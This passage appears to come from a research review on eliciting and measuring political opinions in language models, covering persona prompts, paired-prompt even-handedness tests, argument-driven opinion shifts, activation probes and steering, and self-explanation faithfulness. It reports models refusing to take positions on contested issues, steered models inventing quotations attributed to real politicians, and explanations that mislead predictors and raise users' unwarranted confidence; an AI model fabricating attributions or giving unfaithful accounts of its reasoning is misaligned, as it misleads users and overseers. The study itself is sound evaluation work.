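| Kimi K2.5 | 0.623 | 0.708 | 0.683 | 0.686 | 0.705 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.535 | 0.576 | 0.595 | 0.597 | 0.616 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.626 | 0.654 | 0.651 | 0.658 | 0.665 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 0.607 | 0.683 | 0.676 | 0.681 | 0.695 |

Specifying an occupation increased variety in every model and accounted for more than half of the total gain in most of them. Adding a name, age, race and location then clearly reduced variety in three models. GPT-5.4-mini was less varied with a full life story than with a job title.

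Yao suggests that extra attributes may trigger stereotypes or force each answer to be consistent with more facts. Some of the drop may also come from the wording of the prompts, because the printed example of a Role prompt ends with "Respond from that perspective" and the Basic example has no such instruction.

Part of the gain from adding occupations could come from varying the prompt in any way at all, because each model received the same prompt 20 times without a profile but 20 different prompts with occupations. Yao's test of five personality descriptions, such as "analytical, cautious", gives some idea of the size of this effect. The descriptions produced about 37% of the gain from occupations.

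Human readers also saw little benefit in longer profiles. In 84 blind comparisons, they judged that the Role response contained a broader range of viewpoints 38.1% of the time and the Basic response 28.6% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance. They also chose Role over Pro more often than the reverse, although the distances rose slightly from Role to Pro for most models. The readers had instructions not to count biographical detail as a new viewpoint, but the distance measure can't exclude it.

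### Adding more people and more discussion

Profiles reduced the average number of opinions the models expressed per question, from 338 with no profile to 204 with the most detailed profiles. In samples of equal size, however, the opinions produced with the most detailed profiles were more varied, forming 13% to 61% more clusters depending on the model.

Adding people widened the range more than describing them at greater length did. Yao divided the 20 most detailed people into four groups of five and compared the groups two at a time. Between 59% and 82% of one group's clusters had no close match in the other.

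Because the groups' opinions still overlap, the number of distinct opinions grows more slowly than the number of people. If two groups each produced 40 clusters, and 75% of each group's clusters had no match in the other, they would have about 70 distinct clusters in total rather than 80. A third group would usually add fewer still, because it could repeat opinions from either of the first two. The average distance between opinions barely changed from 5 to 20 people because the new opinions were about as far apart as the existing ones.

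Chance accounts for some of the apparent novelty. When Yao randomly split one model's no-profile answers in half, 29% of the clusters in one half had no match in the other. The groups of five produced far fewer opinions than those halves, and small samples miss more matches, so their chance level is probably higher than 29%.

The form of interaction mattered too. On average, 79% of the clusters from either follow-up questions or group discussions had no match in the other. Yao subtracts the 29% and concludes that about half of the clusters were unique to one form. That estimate is probably too high, because the 29% comes from answers generated without a profile, which resembled one another more than the answers being compared did. Still, a researcher looking for unusual opinions has good reason to try both forms.

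Discussion also reduced the benefit of simulating different people. Moving from no profile to the most detailed one increased the number of clusters by 82% with follow-up questions, 46% with single answers and 15% in discussions. In Yao's examples, simulated people in a discussion come to agree that some men dislike assertive women because of their childhood, and that education is the remedy.

In a separate test with one model, an instruction to disagree did not widen the range of opinion. It raised the number of opinions per question in the later rounds from 71.7 to 120.4, but the average distance between opinions fell slightly, from 0.723 to 0.716, probably because a rebuttal stays close to the point it rebuts. An instruction to contribute new viewpoints lowered the distance further, to 0.680.

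Simpler methods also helped little. Raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1.0 increased the distance by at most 0.004, and adding "Please consider diverse perspectives when responding" increased it by at most 0.015. A job title increased it by between 0.028 and 0.085.

All these distances measure differences in meaning rather than disagreement. "People can reduce global warming" and "People can't reduce global warming" probably have similar vectors, because they share a subject and nearly all their words. Two unrelated arguments for a carbon tax could be much further apart. Some of the questions, such as the one about capitalism, also specified which side to argue. Yao's experiment is therefore better evidence about the variety of reasons a model gives than about whether it will argue against its default answer.

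### The same request from two political sides

Anthropic, which develops Claude, tests that willingness more directly. Its *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a method called paired prompts, in which a model receives the same request twice, once from each side of a political dispute, such as the one over Democratic and Republican healthcare policies. The 1,350 pairs cover 150 topics, mostly American, and include requests for essays, stories, jokes and assessments of evidence.

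Another model grades the responses on three criteria:

- Even-handedness is whether both responses are helpful, with similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence. Three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would score badly.
- Opposing perspectives is whether a response acknowledges the other side, for example through caveats or counterarguments.
- Refusals are responses that decline to help with the request.

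| Model | Even-handedness | Opposing perspectives | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | Below 31% | Below 9% |
| Grok 4 | 96% | 34% | Near 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | 46% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 35% | 3% |
| GPT-5 | 89% | Below 31% | Below 9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | 31% | 9% |

A single prompt can't show whether a model is even-handed. Suppose a model writes a competent essay in favour of a carbon tax, with two caveats. Only the matching request for an essay against the tax shows whether it can argue that side equally well, and whether it adds caveats to every essay or only to those it was trained to treat cautiously. Similarly, a model that refuses 5% of requests might refuse both sides equally or always the same one, and the overall rate would be identical.

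On questions of fact, a model could lose points under these criteria for being accurate. Two essays arguing opposite sides of whether people can reduce global warming should not contain equally strong evidence, because one side has better evidence. A low score for opposing perspectives is not necessarily a fault either, since someone who asks for a persuasive essay may not want counterarguments.

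Anthropic wrote the test, and its own Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the main grader. As a check, Anthropic had GPT-5 grade some of the responses, and the two models agreed on even-handedness 92% of the time. In a similar exercise, human graders agreed 85% of the time. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* explains that the two models differed most over Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes accepted a pair as even-handed when one response was polite and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked, so Llama 4's low score depends partly on which model graded it.

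The comparison between companies is less reliable than the grading. Anthropic tested Claude with its usual system prompt, which includes instructions to be even-handed, but tested GPT-5 and Gemini without a system prompt. Anthropic acknowledges that system prompts can noticeably affect the scores.

Later results reduce this concern for Claude. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, reports that Mythos 5.1 scored 98.3% for even-handedness without a system prompt, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5, while refusals fell from 5.1% to 2.1%. The improvement came from requests to write humorous political stories or to convince the user of a position.

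In October, Anthropic announced an even-handedness score of 99% for three newer models. The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), an article on an automated news site, reports finding no information on how many prompt pairs were used, who or what graded them, or the margin of error. The site ran its own 36 pairs on two of the models, and a judge from outside Anthropic rated 34 to 36 of them even-handed. This is encouraging but can't confirm the 99%, because even a perfect 36 would be compatible with a true failure rate of about 8%.

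### Supplying the arguments for one side

Paired prompts show whether a model can write for either side on request. *MILLSTONE* (Triedman and Shmatikov, 2025) tested whether a model's stated position changes when the prompt contains other people's arguments. It used 107 disputed issues from Encyclopaedia Britannica's ProCon website, along with about a thousand human-written arguments. The model had to choose between two neutrally worded positions, "pro" and "con", under four conditions: no arguments, arguments for one side only, three arguments for one side and one for the other, and equal numbers for each side.

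The researchers ran five models on all the issues and four more on the ten issues that divided the first five most. For each set of arguments, a model earned points only if its most common answer changed:

points = weight × |share of "pro" answers with the arguments − share without|

The weight was 1 for one-sided sets, 2 for three-to-one sets and 3 for balanced sets. The first two kinds each come in two directions, so the weights add up to 9. Dividing the weighted total by 9 and multiplying by 100 gives an "open-mindedness" score.

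Claude Opus 4 had the highest score on the full set, at 7.14, and Llama 3.1 405B had the lowest, at 5.19. On the ten most divisive issues, scores ranged from 5.67 for Grok 3 mini to 10.58 for Grok 3. All of these are far below the maximum of 100, which no sensible model could approach, because a model that always answered "pro" by default would have to switch to "con" even after reading only arguments for "pro". If it followed whichever side had more arguments, and kept its default when they were balanced, it would score 33.

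By default, Claude 3.5 Haiku was evenly divided on whether to take down historic statues. It supported removal every time when given only arguments in favour, and opposed it 97.2% of the time when given only arguments against. When Llama 3.1 405B read only criticism of the Affordable Care Act, the American health insurance law of 2010, it took the critical position in every run. Adding one argument in favour cut that to 6.7% of runs.

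Each of the five models had issues on which even one-sided arguments did little or nothing to change its answer. Occasionally an answer moved in the opposite direction from the arguments. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, became 12.2 percentage points more favourable to a TikTok ban when given arguments against it.

Claude Opus 4 showed 26 such reversals because it often refused to choose a position when the prompt contained no arguments, including in 83.3% of runs on gun control and 74.4% on reparations for slavery. The refusals disappeared once the prompt contained any arguments, even balanced ones, so both the "pro" and the "con" shares could rise, whichever side the arguments supported.

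All nine models are old, and newer ones may shift their positions by more or less than these did. The test also can't distinguish a change in a model's position from a change in how it interprets the task. After reading three documents, the model may treat the question as a request to judge which documents make the better case.

### Three ways of mentioning a country

A prompt can mention a group of people without asking the model to speak as one of them. Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, compared three wordings:

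- "I am from Jordan" describes the user.
- "Answer as if you are from Jordan" assigns the model a role.
- "How do you think someone from Jordan would answer?" asks for a prediction.

They used 101 questions from the World Values Survey, an international study of beliefs, for 13 combinations of country and language. They measured how far each answer was from the distribution of human answers, on a scale from 0 to 1, and calculated

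improvement = distance of the default answer − distance of the new answer

| Model | User's country | Role | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

Asking for a prediction worked best for three of the models, which agrees with what Jang and colleagues found when they asked for survey percentages directly. For Claude, the wording made almost no difference to accuracy. In all four models, the answers moved furthest from the default when the prompt asked for a prediction and least when it only gave the user's country.

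Much of the movement did not bring the answers closer to human ones. GPT-5.4's predictions moved by 0.261 on average but improved by only 0.073. The models did best on religion and poorly on trust in institutions. They also improved little for the United States, Britain and Canada, where human answers were already closer to the default.

Judging by the number of responses, each model seems to have answered each question once per wording and country. This limits the accuracy figures, because one answer can't match a divided public. If 62% of people say yes to a yes-or-no question, the closest single answer is still 0.38 away. Every prompt also ended by telling the model, if unsure, to choose the option that "best matches your view". That fits the first wording but conflicts with the third, so a prompt without this conflict might make the predictions more accurate.

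A model that changes its answer after a user writes "I am from Jordan" may only be adapting to the user, because the sentence does not ask for a Jordanian's opinion. If a simulation record lists "country: Jordan" but not the sentence given to the model, readers cannot tell which of three tasks the model performed.

### What narrows the range

Training a model as an assistant is one reason it expresses a narrow range of opinion. Yao cites studies in which training on people's preferences between responses made a model's outputs less varied, and another in which the chat format itself had this effect. These results fit Jang and colleagues' finding that instruction-tuned models often give the same answer in every run.

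Developers deliberately narrow the range of political opinions that models express by default. Anthropic trains Claude on descriptions of desired traits, one of which is to answer so that nobody could identify it as conservative or liberal. Anthropic also wants Claude to make the best case for most viewpoints if a user asks. A model that met both aims would rarely express a partisan opinion by default but could express many on request.

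Refusals narrow the range of opinion a model expresses, which is easy to miss because researchers often drop them before calculating percentages. Suppose a model refuses in 75 of 100 runs, answers "con" in 20 and answers "pro" in 5. Without the refusals, the result is 80% "con", which describes only a quarter of the runs. Refusals can also remove more answers in some languages than in others. Wedgwood and colleagues got usable answers from Gemini for only 79% of their prediction prompts, and many of the refusals were in Arabic.

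The third cause is that models tend to give typical answers. Studies cited by Yao found that a model given several facts about a person tends to fall back on a familiar type, which makes members of a group sound alike. Different models can also default to the same opinion, so adding another model does not always add another opinion. On 21 of the 107 issues in Triedman and Shmatikov's test, all five models took the same side in more than 90% of runs. Every model agreed in every run that AI is beneficial for society.

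None of these experiments changed how a model was trained while keeping everything else fixed, so they can't show how much each cause contributes.

### What an elicited opinion is evidence of

One successful prompt shows that a model can express an opinion, but no number of failed prompts can show that it can't, because another prompt might work. Someone who asked Claude Opus 4 about gun control without supplying any arguments might have concluded that it couldn't take a position. In Yao's experiment, raising only the temperature would have missed opinions that a job title brought out.

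If a model gives many clear answers on one side and none on the other, as in the climate example, the researcher can still conclude that the missing opinion is rare under that prompt. Many refusals are evidence about the model's safeguards, not about which opinions it could produce without them.

A successful prompt does not show that the model holds the opinion it expresses. A model that scores well on paired prompts has written persuasively for both sides of the same dispute, and Claude 3.5 Haiku both supported and opposed removing statues, depending on what it had just read. If expressing an opinion proved that a model held it, these models would hold hundreds of contradictory opinions. One would expect such contradictions in their output from Kovač and colleagues' account, in which one model contains many perspectives.

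An answer that stays the same despite rewording, different profiles and good opposing arguments is more likely to reflect a settled view. But training can produce a stable answer on a sensitive subject, just as it produces a stable refusal, and the opposing arguments may have been weak. For the statues, an accurate report would give the percentage for each set of arguments and leave out any claim about what Claude believes.

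## Tracing a changed opinion to words in the prompt and to the model's internal states

Claude 3.5 Haiku changed its position on removing statues after it was shown other people's arguments, but that result doesn't show which words mattered or what changed inside the model. Researchers can look for the words by hiding parts of the prompt and running the model again. To study the internal changes, they need a model whose internal numbers they can read and alter, usually an open one. They can also ask the model to explain its answer, but the explanation may be wrong.

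### Searching a prompt for the words that matter

In *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior*, Goethals, Provost and Sedoc (2026) automate the editing that other researchers do by hand. A prompt-counterfactual explanation is a set of words, sentences or whole documents in a prompt that, when hidden, moves a score for the output past a chosen threshold. The set must be minimal, meaning that hiding only some of its parts would not be enough.

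A classifier computes the score from the output alone. Because the output varies from run to run, the method runs each prompt several times and combines the scores. In one example, GPT-2 wrote 100 stories from the prompt "Create a horrible short story about a dog". Some were cheerful, but the average sentiment was negative. Without the word "horrible", the average rose above zero, although the model still wrote some very negative stories.

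The threshold and the way of combining scores are up to the researcher. Someone who wanted almost no very negative stories would have needed a different explanation, or found none. The search has five steps:

1. Run the full prompt several times and calculate the score. If it doesn't exceed the threshold, stop.
2. Replace one part at a time with underscores, and score each version over the same number of runs.
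3. Report every part that brings the score below the threshold on its own.
4. Combine the remaining parts into sets, trying the smallest and most promising first. Report any set that works, and skip larger sets that contain it.
5. Stop after a fixed number of explanations or a time limit. The case studies used five explanations and 60 seconds.

In an invented example, a model simulates a 52-year-old electrician with a few other traits and writes a paragraph on whether people can limit climate change. A classifier scores each paragraph from 0 (they can) to 1 (they can't), and the threshold is an average score of 0.5 over ten runs.

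| Hidden part of the profile | Average score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.62 |
| "52-year-old" | 0.60 |
| "electrician" | 0.56 |
| "You live in Ohio" | 0.61 |
| "You distrust the federal government" | 0.41 |
| "You coach a youth football team" | 0.64 |
| "electrician" and "You live in Ohio" | 0.48 |

The search would report two explanations, the line about distrust and the pair in the last row. With a threshold of 0.4, it would report neither. If the scores within each set of ten have a standard deviation of about 0.2, the drop from 0.62 to 0.41 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.02 to 0.40. The pair's 0.48 could easily be above 0.5 in a second attempt. The researcher should therefore retest any version the search reports, with more runs. Hiding a line, like any edit to a profile, can also change what the model assumes about the rest of the person.

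### Which words made news stories lean right

In a case study on political leaning, Goethals and colleagues had two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 1B, write news stories from real headlines. A classifier, PoliticalBiasBERT, labelled each story left, centre or right. The researchers chose headlines that led to right-leaning stories in most runs, then searched for words that would bring the share of right-leaning stories below five out of ten. They could equally have studied left-leaning stories.

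Given the headline "RFK Jr. challenges Trump to debate after 'Democrat plant' accusation", both models wrote right-leaning stories in 8 of 10 runs. For Llama, hiding "RFK" cut the count to 3, as did hiding "accusation" and "after" together. For OLMo, hiding "Trump", "Democrat" or "accusation" cut the count to 0, and hiding "challenges" or "to" cut it to 1.

The word "to" has no political content, and a drop from 8 to 1 is unlikely to be an accident, so OLMo was probably reacting to the gap in the headline as well as to the missing word. The overall figures support this. The search found an average of 4.77 explanations per headline for OLMo, out of a maximum of five, compared with 3.06 for Llama. Nearly all of OLMo's explanations were single words. If hiding almost any word changes the result, an explanation is weak evidence that the particular word matters.

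With only ten runs per version, the search can also pick out words by chance. Suppose a headline produces right-leaning stories 60% of the time, whichever word is hidden. Any one version would still produce fewer than five right-leaning stories in ten runs about 17% of the time. For a ten-word headline, the search would pick out at least one word 84% of the time, even though none has any effect.

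The follow-up tests are more convincing because they used new headlines. The researchers took the 20 words that appeared most disproportionately in the explanations and picked the 100 unused headlines that contained the most of them. OLMo's stories leaned right 49.8% of the time for these headlines, compared with 38.3% for 100 random ones. When the researchers replaced the 20 words with synonyms, such as "Israeli prime minister" for "Netanyahu", the share fell to 31.4%.

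They did not report what happens when other words in the same headlines are replaced. They did make a similar comparison in a separate case study on the sentiment of stories. Rewording the sentences found by the search lowered the average negative score from 0.39 to 0.28, but rewording randomly chosen sentences lowered it to 0.31, so most of the drop did not depend on which sentences were reworded.

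The method can't explain a model's default behaviour. If a model leans one way whatever the prompt contains, the search finds nothing, which suggests the cause is in the model.

### Reading political perspective inside a model

As a language model processes each token, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, in a series of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which gather information from earlier tokens and each output a short list of numbers. Llama-2 7B has 32 layers with 32 heads each, or 1,024 heads.

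A linear probe is a simple formula that tries to predict something from these numbers:

prediction = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

The x values are one head's activations, and the researcher fits the weights w to examples with known answers. Together, the weights define a direction, and activations further along it produce a higher prediction.

Kim, Evans and Schein (2025), in *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, used probes to look for a liberal–conservative direction in three small, now obsolete models from 2023: Llama-2 7B, Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. Each prompt asked for a statement by one of 552 American politicians, nearly all of them members of the 2019–2021 Congress, and began the reply with "In 2019, [name] said that". The researchers recorded each attention head's activations at that point and fitted a probe for each head to predict the politician's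 DW-NOMINATE score, which is based on lawmakers' votes and runs from −1 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative).

They fitted the probes on half the politicians and tested them on the other half. Predictions from the best single head in each model had a Spearman correlation of 0.85 to 0.86 with the politicians' real scores, compared with about 0.15 when the scores were shuffled. Averaging the best 32 heads gave 0.86 to 0.89. Non-linear probes did no better overall, which supports the idea that the information lies along a straight line.

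Party alone could produce these correlations. If two parties are equal in size and every Republican scores as more conservative than every Democrat, which was roughly true of this Congress, a probe that detected only party would reach a correlation of 0.87. The results therefore don't show that the models distinguish a moderate Republican from a very conservative one. Correlations within each party would test this better.

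A second experiment gives better evidence that the probes detect more than politicians' party labels. Kim, Evans and Schein applied the same probes, without refitting them, to 400 news outlets. The predictions correlated with human ratings of the outlets' slant at 0.72 to 0.80. When the models wrote essays on abortion and immigration, the probes also scored arguments for abortion rights as more liberal than arguments against them.

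### Shifting the internal activity

A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about political perspective, but the model may not use that information when it writes. To test whether it does, Kim, Evans and Schein changed the activations of the most predictive heads at every token:

new activation = old activation + α × σ × w

Here w is the probe's direction, σ is the usual variation in the activations, and α sets the size of the push. A negative α pushes towards the liberal end and a positive α towards the conservative end.

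The models wrote 1,134 short essays on nine issues, including climate change, with α between −30 and 30. GPT-4o rated how liberal or conservative each essay was, and its ratings of a sample agreed closely with those of ten people from across the political spectrum. With at least 64 heads altered, the correlation between α and the rating was 0.61 for Llama-2 and just under 0.4 for the other two models. The intervention worked best on immigration and abortion. When α was below −30 or above 30, the text became incoherent.

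This is evidence that the direction influences what the model writes, because the prompt stayed the same while the activations changed. The moderate correlations show that much of the variation between essays had other causes.

### Newer models and simulated voters

Later work on newer models finds the same kind of direction, but pushing the activations along it has unpredictable effects. In *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam (2026) trained probes for Llama 3.1 8B on 190,491 tweets by members of Congress. Given a random tweet from each party, the probe would correctly tell which was which about 94% of the time. When Tam asked the model for the author's party, it was right 64.4% of the time. The two measures aren't directly comparable, but the activations apparently held more information about party than the model's answers showed.

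Tam then had the model complete 150 political sentences while pushing its activations to the political left or right. Given "Medicare for All would", the model praised "comprehensive health insurance coverage" when pushed left and produced the phrase "a nightmare for taxpayers" when pushed right. It attributed the second phrase to a real Republican congressman, but Tam could not trace the quotation. Other completions also contained apparently invented statements attributed to real people, so anyone using this method to generate opposing opinions would have to check every name and quotation.

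Some of Tam's examples cast doubt on the paper's conclusion that partisan bias can be "precisely located and steered". When Tam steered the model to the right, it still generated an argument against repealing Obamacare. When Tam removed the partisan direction, the model generated a conservative argument that Medicare for All was "a step back for patient care". Tam suggests that partisanship may occupy several directions or re-emerge in later layers. *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models* (2025) accordingly looks for separate directions for different political dimensions instead of a single left–right axis.

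The most relevant follow-up for simulated polls is Zhang's master's thesis, *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models* (2026). Zhang applied the lawmaker method to Llama-2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B and gave the models other tasks. When Zhang pushed Llama-2 or Qwen to the left, the model tended to label the same political statements as more conservative, as if the centre had moved. In Llama 3.1, the direction of this effect depended on how many heads Zhang altered.

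Zhang also told the models to answer as a liberal or a conservative and asked whether they would vote for Joe Biden or Donald Trump. The simulated liberals chose Biden however hard Zhang pushed. The simulated conservatives shifted slightly to the right in two models, but in Llama-2 a conservative push made a vote for Biden more likely. A direction that changes the tone of an essay may therefore have little effect on a simulated vote. The word "liberal" or "conservative" in the prompt may have already fixed the answer, or the vote may depend on what the model has learned about the candidates, which this direction doesn't capture.

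Nourji (2026) extends the method beyond the United States, testing whether models represent the left–right positions of members of the European Parliament and whether the same heads are involved.

### Persona vectors

A persona vector is a direction for a character trait, such as a tendency to flatter the user. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, software can find one from a written description of the trait. It prompts the model to produce some responses that show the trait and others that don't, and calculates

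persona vector = average activation with the trait − average activation without it

Researchers can then measure how far a response lies along the vector, or add it to strengthen the trait or subtract it to weaken the trait. Unlike the lawmaker probe, this method needs no outside scores, so it could provide a direction for a trait like "feels powerless". But the vector reflects only what the model associates with the description, which may be a stereotype.

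A vector that measures a trait well may not control it well. *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026) cites research in which vectors for five standard personality traits were effective as probes but weaker for steering. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that the size of a steering effect depends on the layer, the steering strength and other settings, and that steering that expresses the trait more strongly can also make the text worse.

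Researchers can also check whether a vector changes decisions as well as tone. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) measures how strongly a response expresses the trait, where its activations lie along the vector, and what the model does, such as how much money it shares in a game. A simulated survey could similarly score the explanation and the chosen answer separately, since Zhang's voting results show why both scores are needed.

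### When the profile changes the measuring instrument

Researchers who use probes assume that a direction means the same thing in every context. In *Persona Perspectives*, Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026) found that a one-sentence profile can undermine this assumption. They told eight open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters to respond as "an American liberal Democrat" or "an American conservative Republican".

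For Llama 3.1 8B, they measured where 9,493 common words lay on a liberal–conservative direction and a good–bad direction, recalculating both directions for each profile. With no instructions, a word's two positions were unrelated (a correlation of 0.02). Words closer to "liberal" were also closer to "good" with the liberal profile (0.75), as were words closer to "conservative" with the conservative profile (0.79). The other models changed in similar ways.

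The researchers then trained probes for truth and morality on uncontroversial statements, without a profile in the prompt. The probes remained accurate on most such statements when a profile was added, but on disputed subjects their outputs shifted toward the profile's views. For moral positions typical of conservatives, the median probability that the action was acceptable ranged across probes from 3% to 21% with the liberal profile and from 67% to 97% with the conservative one.

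A company that monitored simulated respondents with a probe developed on the default assistant could therefore misread them. Kozlowski and colleagues did not test a probe for political leaning in this way, but anyone using one on a silicon sample should check it with profiles in place. Long simulated interviews may need repeated checks, because Lu and colleagues found that a model can drift from its default character during a conversation without being told to.

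Even with the conservative profile, the model rarely denied the reality of climate change, and the probes classified many conservative factual claims as untrue.

### What an edit and an intervention each establish

Hiding "You distrust the federal government" in the invented example shows that the electrician's pessimism depends on that line, but not how. The line may lead the model to write as a more conservative person, or it may suggest that government climate policy will fail. Either effect would produce the same scores.

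The researcher can test the first possibility by keeping the line hidden and pushing the activations in the conservative direction. If the pessimism returns, a more conservative perspective is enough to produce it. The researcher can also keep the line visible and remove the conservative direction from the activations. If the pessimism disappears, the line probably produces it through that direction.

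| Method | What a clear result supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding words | The answer depends on those words in this prompt | How the model uses them |
| Reading a probe | The activations contain the information | Whether the model uses it |
| Shifting activations | The direction can influence the answer | Whether ordinary prompts work the same way |

A failed intervention is hard to interpret because, as Tam's examples show, removing one direction may leave the same information elsewhere in the model. A successful one can also mislead, because a strong push may create activations that no ordinary prompt would produce. Both methods would be more convincing with a control, such as hiding an irrelevant phrase of the same length or pushing equally hard in a random direction.

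Anyone with access to a model and the saved prompt can hide words in the prompt, but reading or shifting activations requires the model's internal files, which companies don't release for most leading models.

### Whether the model can explain its own answer

Asking the model why it gave an answer is much easier. One test of an explanation is whether it helps someone predict the model's answer to a slightly different question. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models this way, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, using 7,000 pairs of questions on subjects such as health, income and moral dilemmas.

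In most pairs, the questions described two people who differed in one or two traits. Five other models saw the first question and answer and predicted the answer to the second question, with and without the explanation. The researchers calculated

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If an explanation raises accuracy from 80% to 86%, it removes 6 of the 20 percentage points of error, which counts as a gain of 30%. The gains ranged from 11% to 37%, so the explanations contained useful information, but most of the errors remained.

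The explanations helped least with moral dilemmas, the closest of these subjects to contested opinions. The average gain there was 6%, compared with 43% for diabetes. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to either drive straight on and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It drove on and explained that it would not take active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved. Across the models tested, 5% to 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer.

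Mayne and colleagues also replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations worked better, which the researchers take as evidence of self-knowledge, but the difference was small. For the Claude models, the gain was 30.2% with their own explanations and 28.0% with another model's, so most of the benefit came from information that a model without access to Claude's internal states could also provide.

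People may benefit even less from explanations. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) had 28 people predict GPT-4's answers to altered factual questions. With explanations, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. That is about 14 more correct predictions out of 700, which could be chance. These results are better evidence that explanations make people overconfident than they are for Hong and Roth's conclusion that explanations help people understand a model.

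A stricter test is to ask the model for a small edit that would change its own answer, then give it the edited text and see whether the answer changes. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, did this with ten Llama and Qwen models, on film reviews and on judging whether one sentence follows from another. Larger models succeeded more often, and each doubling in size added about 12 percentage points to the success rate. When the researchers had the models identify the key evidence first, the edits were smaller and closer to what people considered important, but they changed the answer less often, so they were not more accurate as explanations.

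Earlier studies reported less encouraging results. Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025), in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, found that models' answers often contradicted their own edits. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) reports that models could make edits that changed their answers, but struggled to keep the edits small and did not spontaneously try to predict their own response.

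Explanations are also harder to interpret when the model is simulating a person. If a researcher asks the electrician why people can't limit climate change, the model may reply, "I've watched Washington waste money for thirty years." The model is answering as the character would, so its reply may not describe how it produced the first answer. Neither Mayne and colleagues nor Hong and Roth tested explanations given in character.

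The researcher can still use the reply to choose what to test. Since the electrician's reason refers to the line about distrust, the researcher can hide that line and run the prompt again. If the average score stays at 0.62, the line was not needed for the answer, even if the reason sounded convincing.
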